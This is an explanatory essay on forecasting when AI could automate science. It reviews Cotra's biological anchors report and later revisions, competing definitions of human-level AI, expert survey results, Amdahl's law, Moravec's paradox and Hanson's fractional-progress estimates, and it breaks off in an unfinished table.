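# Forecasting AI timelines from capability trends and the prospect of automated science

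## What a timeline forecast is, and what compute-based forecasts leave out

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Some forecasters ask when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others ask when AI will be able to do the work that advances science and technology. A forecast usually gives the probability of reaching the chosen level by various years, such as 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052. People tend to quote the median, which is the year when the probability reaches 50%.

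A timeline forecast needs to estimate how advanced AI systems are now, how fast they are advancing, and how advanced they must become. If all three are measured on the same scale, dividing the remaining distance by the speed gives the time left. A walker who has covered 30 of 100 kilometres and walks 5 kilometres an hour will arrive in 14 hours. AI progress has no obvious unit like the kilometre, and forecasters disagree about what to use. The best-known forecast of the early 2020s used computation.

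Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train the network instead of writing out instructions for each task. They repeatedly feed it examples, compare its output with the right answer, and adjust the parameters so that the next output is a little closer. A language model is a neural network that learns in this way to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, and can then answer questions or write programs. Researchers call the amount of arithmetic used in training "compute" and count it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10^23 FLOP. Researchers test what a trained system can do with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a collection of photographs to sort into categories.

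### How the Biological Anchors report worked

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, posted her report on "biological anchors" in September 2020. She warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) that the report might well contain errors and did not yet represent her employer's view. She asked in which year an AI project could first afford the compute to train a "transformative model", meaning a single model which, running in many copies, would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. This question is narrower than when AI will transform the world.

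Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published a guide to the report in 2022. *Grokking bioanchors* lists the reasons for putting compute at the centre. Many ideas behind modern AI were decades old and began to outperform other approaches only when researchers could run them on much larger computers. Performance also rises fairly regularly with compute, and compute has a unit of measurement, which "data" and "algorithms" lack.

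Cotra began by estimating how much compute it would take to train a transformative model. Nobody knows the amount, but the human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so she came up with six ways to estimate how much computation had gone into "training" a brain. She weighted each by how plausible she found it.

| Anchor | What it supposes the training must match | Median estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
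|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network, with training examples of 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | The brain's processing speed, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with examples of 1,000 to a million seconds | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
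| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with examples of a million to a billion seconds | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation of nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor falls well short of the true requirement.

The lifetime and evolution anchors count computation directly. For evolution, Cotra supposed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm. The three neural network anchors, which carry 65% of the weight, rest on a product:

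training compute ≈ (FLOP per subjective second) × (subjective seconds per training example) × (number of training examples)

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process what a person processes in one second, which for reading is three or four words. The first factor comes from estimates of the brain's computing speed. The number of examples is derived from the size of the network using scaling laws, which are relationships researchers had measured between a network's size, its data and its performance.

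The middle factor, the "effective horizon length", is roughly the amount of work a model must do before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, gives the example that recognising a cat takes a person a second, while writing a scientific paper can take months, so a million attempts at writing a paper would take vastly more computation than a million attempts at recognising a cat. But long tasks may break into short ones. A model that has learned to write a good next sentence can produce an essay by doing so repeatedly, without training on whole essays. Whether research breaks up in the same way was an open question, so Cotra let the horizon range from one second to a billion seconds, about 32 years. Each thousandfold increase in the horizon raises the median estimate about 300-fold, and she named this factor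 as her largest source of uncertainty.

Next came speed, meaning how quickly a project's purchasing power would grow. Cotra projected three trends:

- better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years;
- the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, until it had fallen a millionfold;
- spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

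Multiplied together, these give growth of about 2.5 times a year in "effective compute", which is raw computation adjusted for how well algorithms use it.

The starting point is GPT-3, at 10^23 FLOP, and the medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10^34 FLOP, about 300 billion times more. At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, closing that gap takes about 29 years, which leads to 2049. In her full calculation, Cotra used the whole spread of requirements, allowed for a burst of spending before 2025 and applied the limits on each trend. This gave about an 8% chance before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had.

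### How it fared

The inputs to Cotra's forecast can already be checked, though its median cannot yet be. *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a 2026 blog post from Astral Codex Ten, compares the growth she assumed with later measurements by Epoch AI. She assumed that effective compute would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of about 10.7. Her assumptions about spending and the price of computation were close. Her largest error was on algorithms, where she assumed gains of about 30% a year and the measured figure was 200%. She also failed to anticipate that companies would train their models for longer, which was a smaller factor.

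The comparison draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, which was mainly about a successor to Cotra's model. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which appears to be that report card, has somewhat different numbers, with growth of 2.5 times a year assumed in the successor model and about 12 times measured. In both sets of numbers, the measured annual multiple for effective compute is three to five times the assumed one. Using 10.7 in the simple division above shortens the 29 years to about 11.

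Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress. She relied mainly on a single study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that by 2019 networks needed 44 times less compute to match the image-recognition score that AlexNet had reached in 2012, a halving every 16 months. Cotra then assumed a slower rate for a transformative model, because researchers can aim directly at a simple benchmark but not at a model that does not exist yet, and because such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Both points were sensible, but later work found that measured progress is about ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where the simplest improvements have already been made, and matching AlexNet was an easy task. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the recent gain at about threefold a year, from better training techniques and better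 data. That figure is less certain than a count of chips. As *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* acknowledges, some improvements work for one family of models and do not carry over to the next, so the measured rate may overstate real progress.

Cotra had acknowledged the weakness herself, writing in the report that of its four main components, she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. The blogger Nostalgebraist also argued at the time that an elaborate model can depend on one or two rough guesses, though he mainly criticised the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper and mentioned algorithms only in passing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra had entered core quantities such as the halving times as single fixed values, which made the forecast too confident. The forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early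 as those many forecasters now consider most likely, which supports his objection. The anchors drew most of the ridicule but mattered much less. According to Astral Codex Ten, removing all of them except the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the median.

The rerun of the successor model suggests that the problem with the method was more than one wrong number. Tom Davidson built that model in 2023 by adding the effect of AI on the pace of research to Cotra's framework, and it originally forecast full automation of the economy around 2040. In *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, the measured growth rates alone bring the date forward to late 2034. The rest of the move, to about 2030, comes from a change unrelated to compute growth, an estimate that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. That estimate is a judgement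 about present abilities and, according to the post, is hard to ground in data.

Cotra's own revision went the same way. In 2020 she had put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at about 15%. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised that to 35% and moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. Part of the change came from correcting her estimate of the 2020 price of computation, which had been nearly ten times too high. Her most important reason was that she now thought it would be enough to automate most of machine-learning research and engineering, because those systems would speed up the building of the rest. She had previously pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, including scientific research. She also noted that scores on some benchmarks had risen notably faster than forecasters had predicted.

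### What a count of computation leaves out

The first thing the forecast leaves out is whether a system of the required size could do science. It estimates when somebody will be able to afford the compute, and assumes that a working system would probably follow. Karnofsky, who thought the report the best forecast available in 2021, called this the assumption that "computing power is the bottleneck". A developer must also hire researchers, run experiments and, above all, find a way to give the model a huge number of attempts at the task that matters. That is simple when the task is sorting photographs, but it may be prohibitively hard when the task is choosing a research problem, because it can take years to find out whether the problem was worth choosing. Cotra allowed for unforeseen obstacles in general terms, saying that her model probably gave too much weight to very early dates. She thought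 it also gave too little weight to late ones, because by then researchers would have found routes other than scaling up the methods of 2020.

The second omission is test evidence of how close AI systems already are to the forecast capability. A forecast that runs from GPT-3's compute to a brain's gives almost no indication of what a system halfway along should be able to do. Cotra wrote in 2022 that she had been unsure what her framework implied for the next few years, and asked how good at coding a mouse would be if people had bred it for coding over millennia. Surprising test results were therefore hard to use in the calculation, since they could mean that the target was nearer than the anchors implied or only that the tests were easy. Later forecasters have tried to include this evidence. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes how the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates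 the compute needed for a fully automated programmer from the length of the tasks that AI systems can already complete. Cotra has since joined METR, which measures those task lengths, and reported in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that software forecasts she had made that January already felt much too conservative.

In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI*, Karnofsky still preferred compute because researchers shared no scale of AI ability. He had often heard one friend in the field call a result huge while another called it minor. He compared his approach to watching water warm from 70 to 150 degrees Fahrenheit and predicting that it will bubble at 212, though nothing is bubbling yet. That prediction depends on knowing the boiling point, and Cotra's anchors, which estimated the equivalent threshold for AI, ranged from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP.

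Three other kinds of evidence bear on what the compute count leaves out. The first is the record of progress over decades, from which a forecaster can judge what share of the distance to human ability AI has covered and how long the rest would take at that pace. The second is what present systems can do and how quickly that is changing, as measured by benchmarks and similar tests. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score too high for the test to separate them. The third comes from breaking scientific research into tasks and judging which of them present or near-future AI could take over.

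## What would count as human-level science

To estimate how far AI is from doing science, forecasters first have to define the endpoint. They have used at least six definitions. Some cover every kind of human work and others only the programming inside an AI company, yet people often quote the resulting dates side by side as forecasts of "human-level AI" or "AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

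### Six finish lines

The target closest to science itself is PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* uses the name for AI that can "essentially automate all of the human activities needed to speed up" science and technology, whether as one system or many specialised ones. He chose this target because it is narrower than AGI but, he thought, still enough to transform the world. His examples are mostly desk work, such as reading papers, writing instructions for experiments and designing manufacturing processes. He does not state who would do the physical lab work, how much the system may cost, or how much faster science would have to go.

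The term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) comes from a series of surveys of AI researchers by AI Impacts and its collaborators. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) defined HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". An earlier survey required only a machine that could do most professions as well as a typical person. The newer definition is much stricter, because it isn't met if people can still do even one task better or more cheaply.

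The same surveys also asked a smaller group about the full automation of labour. An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people, and labour is fully automated when this is true of every occupation. Both questions exclude jobs for which being human is itself a qualification, such as serving on a jury, and both tell respondents to consider whether automation is feasible, not whether anyone adopts it. Sarma and colleagues wrote in their RAND review that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the wording of the question excludes deployment.

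The AI Futures Project defines two milestones within the AI industry. An automated coder exists when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. A superhuman AI researcher exists when the company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team without AI. Both definitions compare AI alone with people alone, so the company might still do best with both. People could therefore remain better at some parts of the job after either milestone is reached, which the definition of HLMI does not allow.

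In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use any channel available to a remote worker, and carries out tasks lasting days or weeks without supervision. Its developer can run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It can order materials and direct experiments, but Amodei allows that the response time of the physical world may limit it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found this description too vague to check, so its *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* lists what such a system should be able to automate: virtually all AI research and development, the remote part of research in most fields, and the great majority of office jobs that people can do remotely. The system has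 to be able to do this for any one company at a time, since there might not be enough computers to do it everywhere at once.

| Finish line | What AI must be able to do | Physical work | Cost | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | The programming at an AI company | No | Only through the company's preference | Not required |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI research as a whole | No | Only through the company's preference | Not required |
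| Powerful AI | Remote intellectual work in most fields | Directs it but does not do it | No comparison with human wages | Not required, but computers for millions of copies must exist |
| PASTA | All the human work needed to speed up science and technology | Unclear | Not stated | Not required |
| HLMI | Every task | Yes, read literally | Must be cheaper than people | Explicitly excluded |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | Yes | Must be cheaper than people | Explicitly excluded |

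### How the choice moves the date

The surveys asked researchers drawn from the same population about two different milestones, and the answers show how much a forecast can depend on the milestone chosen. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives comparable results for all three rounds. Each date below is the year by which the combined forecast reaches the stated probability.

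| Survey year | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | Full automation of labour, 10% | Full automation of labour, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every job, since a job is made up of tasks. HLMI should therefore arrive at the same time as full automation or later, but respondents' median forecasts put it 77 years earlier in the 2016 survey, 104 years earlier in 2022 and 69 years earlier in 2023.

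Forecasts for individual occupations and tasks are inconsistent in the same way. On the plain medians in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), respondents asked to name a year gave even odds of HLMI in 40 years, but of automating the job of AI researcher in 50. The 2017 paper, which combined the answers by region, reported longer waits for an automated AI researcher, from 80 years among respondents who had studied in Europe to about 124 among those who had studied in North America. In 2023, respondents gave even odds of AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics in 27 years, but of HLMI, which would include solving it, in 24.

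Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap. The first of several possible explanations they offer is that the two questions describe the same event and respondents are reacting to the difference in wording. Wording does affect answers in these surveys. In 2023, respondents asked for the year when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities at fixed years gave answers implying 34 years, twice as long for an identical definition. The gap between HLMI and full automation is closer to a factor of four, 24 years against 93, so wording would need to have a much larger effect here than it has elsewhere.

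Another difference is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents who expected a war or a collapse may therefore have given later dates for full automation, but this is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap. In 2016, the median probability within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation. For disruption to explain the whole difference, respondents would have had to think it about 99.9% likely.

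Respondents evidently didn't think physical labour was the main obstacle to automation, though they may also have pictured manual labour when they read "occupations" and mental work when they read "tasks". When the 2023 survey asked people to name a job that would be among the last to become automatable, the most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the life, physical and social sciences (77) and healthcare practitioners (56). In 2016 the typical respondent gave even odds of an automated truck driver in 10 years and an automated surgeon in 30, both well before an automated AI researcher. The respondents were computer scientists, so they may have overrated the difficulty of their own work.

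Some respondents may have answered a question about adoption despite the instruction to consider feasibility. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* repeats that instruction at the point where respondents name the last job to be automated. The Bayesian Investor Blog (2017) suggested that the words "tasks" and "better" are ambiguous enough to confuse people.

The best explanation is that thinking about particular jobs changes people's answers. Before the question about full automation, respondents had to estimate when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher would be automated, and then do the same for a job of their own choosing that would be among the last to go. Someone who has just imagined a very hard job to automate will probably be more cautious than someone who has read one abstract sentence about "every task". This would explain why the gap appears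 in all three surveys, although nobody has tested it by asking about HLMI after the same list of jobs. Either answer could be the better one, because concrete examples may reveal real obstacles or may draw attention to a few unusual jobs.

The answers about full automation are also unstable. The median date moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier by 2023, while the median for HLMI moved by one year and then by 13. The trend for research is clearer. In the journal version of the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that the expected date for automating the job of AI researcher had moved earlier since 2016, while the dates for surgeon, salesperson and truck driver had moved later.

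The milestones could also be only months apart. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Late that year Redwood Research described what would have to happen for that forecast to come true. In this scenario, AI takes over research engineering in December 2026, all of AI research in February 2027, and the rest of what powerful AI requires in March. The milestones are close together because each one speeds up the work needed to reach the next. Redwood thought this sequence unlikely and gave about a 6% chance of powerful AI by early 2027. The scenario differs from the survey responses both in how hard each milestone is and in whether reaching one helps with the next.

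### The stages of scientific work

A forecaster interested in science needs to know which parts of it a given finish line covers. Research can be divided into six stages, although real projects loop back through them:

1. choosing a question worth answering;
2. forming a hypothesis, or an idea for a method;
3. designing and running the test;
4. analysing the results;
5. judging whether the result is correct and whether it matters;
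6. communicating it to others.

The automated coder covers only part of stages 3 and 4, and only in fields where the experiments are computer programs. The superhuman AI researcher covers all six stages, but only in AI research, where experiments run on computers. There is some reason to expect a gap between the two. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed AI researchers about their own work, and they thought engineering tasks were easier to automate than coming up with ideas, citing difficulties with reasoning, novelty and reliability.

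Survey milestones that sound like "doing research" often leave stages out. One 2023 milestone requires a machine-learning study and a paper good enough for a leading conference, but researchers supply a one-sentence question, so the system doesn't have to choose one. The combined forecast was 19 years for this milestone and 12 years for replicating a published study, where the hypothesis and design are also given. By contrast, a mathematics milestone in the 2016 survey explicitly includes coming up with the theorems as well as proving them.

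AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, takes minutes to predict a structure that can take a laboratory months to determine. It performs this one step of the research extremely well. Biologists chose the problem decades earlier, did the laboratory work to determine the structures the program learned from, and tested its predictions against structures it had not seen. AlphaFold speeds up science but meets none of the six definitions, so under these definitions a system can speed up science without doing it.

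A machine that finds a proof comes closer to human-level science. If people pose the conjecture and a system proves it, the system has handled the hypothesis and the test, and proof-checking software can confirm that every step is valid. In most other sciences, correctness takes longer to establish because other laboratories have to repeat the result. But software cannot confirm that a theorem was worth proving, so a system could produce publishable proofs every day and still depend on mathematicians to tell it which problems to work on. Karnofsky proposes training other AIs as judges, for instance to predict from a paper's text whether later researchers will cite it. Such a judge would learn what scientists have rewarded in the past, which may be a poor guide to unusual work.

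A system might do everything except the laboratory work, choosing the question, designing the experiment, telling technicians what to do and writing up what they find. It would count as powerful AI, which by definition works remotely, but not as HLMI or full automation of labour, because people would still do the laboratory work. Whether it would count as PASTA depends on whether pipetting is one of the "human activities needed", which Karnofsky leaves open.

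Below, "human-level science" means AI that can do the human work at all six stages, across most fields, with technicians or robots carrying out physical steps under its direction. An AI that relies on them for laboratory work still counts, because a scientist who employs technicians is still doing science. The definition does not specify how much faster science would go.

### Why automating most of the work is not enough

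Computer designers have a formula for this problem. Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that can use them, and that the rest soon takes up most of the running time. Applied to research, the formula now called Amdahl's law is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work, measured in time, that AI takes over, and s is how many times faster AI does it. A system might handle eight of the ten tasks in a project and save little time if the other two take up most of the schedule.

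If AI does 80 weeks' worth of a 100-week project 100 times faster, those 80 weeks shrink to 0.8. The other 20 weeks are unchanged, so the project takes 20.8 weeks, about 4.8 times faster than before. If AI does 95 weeks' worth at that speed, the project takes 5.95 weeks, about 17 times faster. Even if the AI worked instantly, the project could go at most 5 times faster in the first case and 20 times faster in the second. Making the AI faster therefore helps much less than raising the share of work it does from 80% to 95%, and the overall speedup depends mostly on the last few tasks that haven't been automated.

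The usual reply is that people rearrange the work to shorten the slow step. Suppose the 20 remaining weeks are spent testing ten chemical compounds in the laboratory, one after another, at two weeks each. If the AI's analysis can rule out six compounds beforehand, the laboratory needs only eight weeks, the project takes 8.8, and the speed-up rises from 4.8 to about 11. With enough benches, technicians could test all ten at once. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay on automation in ordinary jobs, makes the related point that automating one task changes how much a firm gains from automating another, so firms may adopt a whole package of tools instead of automating one task at a time.

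This is a good reply to treating the 4.8 as a fixed ceiling, but it works less well when the slow step cannot shrink, as when researchers need to see what a drug does to patients over five years. The remaining human work can also grow. EIG notes that this work can become more valuable while a human bottleneck persists, and that demand also expanded when cash machines changed the work of bank tellers. If AI produces many more hypotheses and papers, judging them may become the new slow step. Amdahl's law therefore gives the speed-up for work organised as it is now. The eventual speed-up depends on how much of the remaining time people can remove by redesigning the work, which differs between, say, mathematics and medicine.

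Amdahl's law also exposes a weakness in PASTA as a forecasting target, since science could accelerate before or after PASTA arrives. Karnofsky defines PASTA by which activities AI can perform and sets no minimum for how much faster science must become. He expects it to lead to "explosive" progress because AI systems can be copied, which would remove the shortage of human minds. But a system could automate every human activity in a field and still wait years for its experiments to finish. It could also be so expensive that few people ran it. On the other hand, a system that left 5% of the work to people could make research 17 times faster without qualifying as PASTA.

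Some forecasters set a numerical threshold. Redwood Research requires AI working alone to advance AI research at least about as fast as human labour would. The survey questions on an "intelligence explosion" use a tenfold speedup, which under Amdahl's law requires AI to take over work that now fills at least 90% of research time, however fast the AI is. In 2016 the median respondent, told to suppose that HLMI existed, gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years and an 80% chance that it would do so within thirty.

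## Judging by eye how far AI has come

After choosing an endpoint, a forecaster has to estimate how far AI is from it. The simplest way is to judge from what AI systems can do now. Some people place the systems on a human scale, such as years of school, and ask how quickly AI is climbing it. Others ask researchers what share of the distance to human ability their own field has covered. Neither method uses a test, so the answer depends heavily on what the person judging finds impressive.

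### School years, jobs and animals

In 2021, Karnofsky described how convenient it would be if AI advanced through school like a student. A system would pass a science exam for ten-year-olds, later one for eleven-year-olds, and eventually earn a PhD and do Nobel-worthy work. If these steps came at regular intervals over decades, anyone could estimate when AI would be able to do a scientist's job. People who expect AI to take over jobs in order, from truck drivers to scientists, imagine a similar progression.

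Karnofsky doubted that AI would acquire skills in the order people do. Children learn to recognise a cat years before they learn chess, but chess programs were superhuman by 1997, while telling dogs from cats in photographs was still hard enough in 2013 to be the subject of a public programming challenge. He thought AI might instead match insects at their hardest mental tasks, then mice, then monkeys and finally people. A system at the level of a mouse could not pass any school exam, so there might be few signs of scientific ability until AI was very close to having it. He also considered ranking tasks by how long they take a person, an idea that researchers later turned into a measurement.

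Even a child's progress is hard to judge without knowing what adults can do. Someone who had watched a child from birth to age eight, but had never met an adult, would have no reason to think the child was about a third of the way to making an original scientific discovery.

Karnofsky concluded that experts would dispute any vertical axis for a graph of AI ability. Cotra had run into the same problem in her biological anchors report. Some machine-learning experts pointed out that AI could already see about as well as people and beat them at almost every strategy game, and they thought transformative AI was attainable in a decade or two. Others stressed that the same systems needed a lot of data and were bad at transferring a skill to a slightly different setting, and they thought several major breakthroughs were still missing.

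Three years later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, used almost exactly the scale that Karnofsky had thought too convenient to count on. In "From GPT-4 to AGI", the first chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he compared GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to a preschooler because it could string together a few plausible sentences but could barely count to five. He compared GPT-3 to an elementary-school student because it could correct grammar and do very basic arithmetic. He compared GPT-4, released in 2023, to a smart high-school student because it could write and debug fairly sophisticated programs and outscored the great majority of students on American high-school exams.

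Aschenbrenner then matched the steps to growth in effective compute. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, training compute grew 3,000- to 10,000-fold, and he estimated that better algorithms had the effect of another 10- to 100-fold increase. He expected effective compute to grow about 100,000-fold again in the four years after GPT-4, which would bring a second jump of the same size, from clever pupil to something like a PhD-level expert, by 2027. He expected further gains from what he called "unhobbling", such as giving models tools and letting them work through problems in steps.

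The weak point is the assumption that equal multiples of compute produce equal steps on a human scale. Nobody has shown that, for a machine, going from preschool level to the end of high school is as big a step as going from there to a doctorate. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed", but still thought it informative.

People who know the systems well also place them at different levels. The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields* reported that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, described GPT-3 as having the intelligence of a toddler. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, gave a third assessment at the launch of GPT-5, which Sun (2025) quotes in *OpenAI Launches GPT-5, Its Most Advanced Model Yet*.

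| Model | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Murati, 2024 | Altman, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Preschooler | Not placed | Not placed |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Elementary-school pupil | Toddler | High-school student |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Clever high-school pupil | Clever high-school pupil | College student |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Not placed | Not placed | PhD-level expert |

These differences matter because they imply different speeds of progress, and extrapolating those speeds would give very different dates for the same goal. If a toddler is 2 years old, an elementary-school pupil 8, a high-school pupil 17 and a college student 20, then Murati's comparison implies that AI advanced by 15 years of human development in the three years from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Aschenbrenner's implies 9 years and Altman's 3. Altman was launching a product when he made his comparison, which is a reason to discount it.

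Trent Kannegieter (2024) objected to the human scale itself in *AI Timelines and National Security*. He pointed out that competent high-school pupils could do many jobs that GPT-4 could not, and argued that a model as able as a pupil would already have been doing far more of that work. A typical pupil cannot write a shopping list in iambic pentameter, but almost certainly won't invent court cases for a legal brief, as language models had done. Some of his examples will date quickly, but his general point does not depend on them. An exam is a useful sign of what a person can do because people who pass it usually have many other abilities that it does not test, whereas a language model can have the tested ability without the others.

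AI progressed through school exams in roughly the expected order, and took about four years instead of decades. Karnofsky was too doubtful about this, but he was right that reaching a given exam level would be little evidence that AI could do the other things a person at that level can do.

### Moravec's paradox

Computers have often mastered tasks that people find hard before tasks that people find easy. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox.

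Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to make the brain extremely good at both, and so people do them without effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People find it difficult because they are still bad at it, so a machine does not need to be very good to match them.

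Erdil (2024) reworked this explanation in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, calling the result speculative. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take roughly 100 terabytes to store, while the human genome holds about 400 megabytes. The genome is therefore too small to specify the connections. Evolution shaped the brain's layout and its way of learning, and each person learns the rest within a lifetime. Erdil expects the brain's design to be hardest to match for evolutionarily old skills where doing better greatly helped animals survive and reproduce. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, unlike language and mathematics.

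Erdil also explains why the pattern surprises people. People tend to call a skill easy when almost everyone is equally good at it, and evolution has brought everyone close to the same high standard in skills such as walking. Mathematical research looks hard because the best researchers may be ten times more productive than others. His rough forecasting rule is that, among skills in which people have had equal training, AI will tend to automate earlier those in which the best people are furthest ahead of the typical person. By this rule, AI should automate the abstract reasoning in scientific research before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons.

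The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox has no predictive power. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology, he argues that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers ignore the many tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as playing noughts and crosses, because they are dull, and avoid the many that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs, because they make no progress on them. The remaining tasks are hard for only one side, so what is hard for people seems to be easy for computers, and vice versa.

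He offers a good counterexample, vision, which is ancient and useful to almost every animal. It was a standard illustration of the paradox until about 2012, when neural networks running on graphics chips suddenly became much better at recognising objects. The main ideas behind those networks already existed when Moravec published his book. A forecaster who relied on the paradox in 2011 would have expected vision to stay difficult for AI.

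Robots still fit Moravec's description fairly well. In Quanta Magazine's *Why do humanoid robots still struggle with the small stuff* (2026), researchers at the companies that make Atlas and Digit, two leading humanoid robots, would not claim that their machines could reliably manage any staircase or doorway they encounter. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) takes its figure from Stanford University's AI Index. Narayanan's warning applies here too, since robotics could have a breakthrough as sudden as the one in vision.

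The paradox has opposing implications for judging how far AI is from human-level science. A school scale assumes that anyone who has reached one class can do everything taught in the classes below, which is plainly untrue of AI systems. But the skills they lack are often physical ones that a scientist can leave to technicians, so AI might do science while still unable to clear a table. Narayanan would reject this conclusion because he thinks computers reason well only in closed settings such as chess, where the rules are complete and feedback is immediate, and that replacing human experts in open-ended scientific research remains an unsolved problem.

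### Hanson's fractional progress

Robin Hanson, an economist who worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, judged progress in AI without comparing it to children or animals. In 2012 he returned to a conference on probability methods in AI after two decades away. The most impressive demonstration he saw there was a program that described short videos in sentences, about 27% of which human judges rated true. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that his field had come 5 to 10% of the way to human-level ability in 20 years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few colleagues with similar experience roughly agreed.

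If a field moves at a steady speed, the rest is division:

total time = years observed / fraction covered

time remaining = total time − years observed

At a rate of 5–10% of the distance every twenty years, reaching human level would take 200 to 400 years from the starting point. Hanson called this an "outside view" calculation, meaning that it extrapolates the past rate of progress without a theory of how anyone will solve the remaining problems.

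Up to 2017 Hanson put the same question to experts he met at conferences and private events. He asked them to judge their field as it was defined 20 years earlier, because they might otherwise pick out, with hindsight, the areas that had gone well. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists the replies. Melanie Mitchell gave 5% for reasoning by analogy, and Murray Shanahan gave 10% for knowledge representation, the study of how to store facts in a form that programs can reason with. The highest answer below human level was 20%, from Claire Cardie for natural language processing. Two people said that constraint satisfaction, which means finding solutions that obey a set of rules, as in timetabling, had already passed human level 20 years earlier. About half of those who commented on the pace saw some acceleration.

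In 2020 AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* compared these replies with a larger set from the organisation's 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. Respondents had said which area they had worked in longest, for how long, and what fraction of the distance between the area's state when they started and roughly human-level ability it had since covered. The analysis left out four of the 111 answers that put progress at 100% or more. It applied Hanson's formula to each of the other 107, counted the remaining years from 2020, and took the median.

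One person told Hanson in 2012 that the past 20 years of progress had covered 5% of the distance. At that rate, the whole distance would take 400 years. Subtracting the 20 years already past and the 8 years from 2012 to 2020 leaves 372 years from 2020, which is also the median for Hanson's whole sample.

| Respondents | Number of answers | Median years to human level, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
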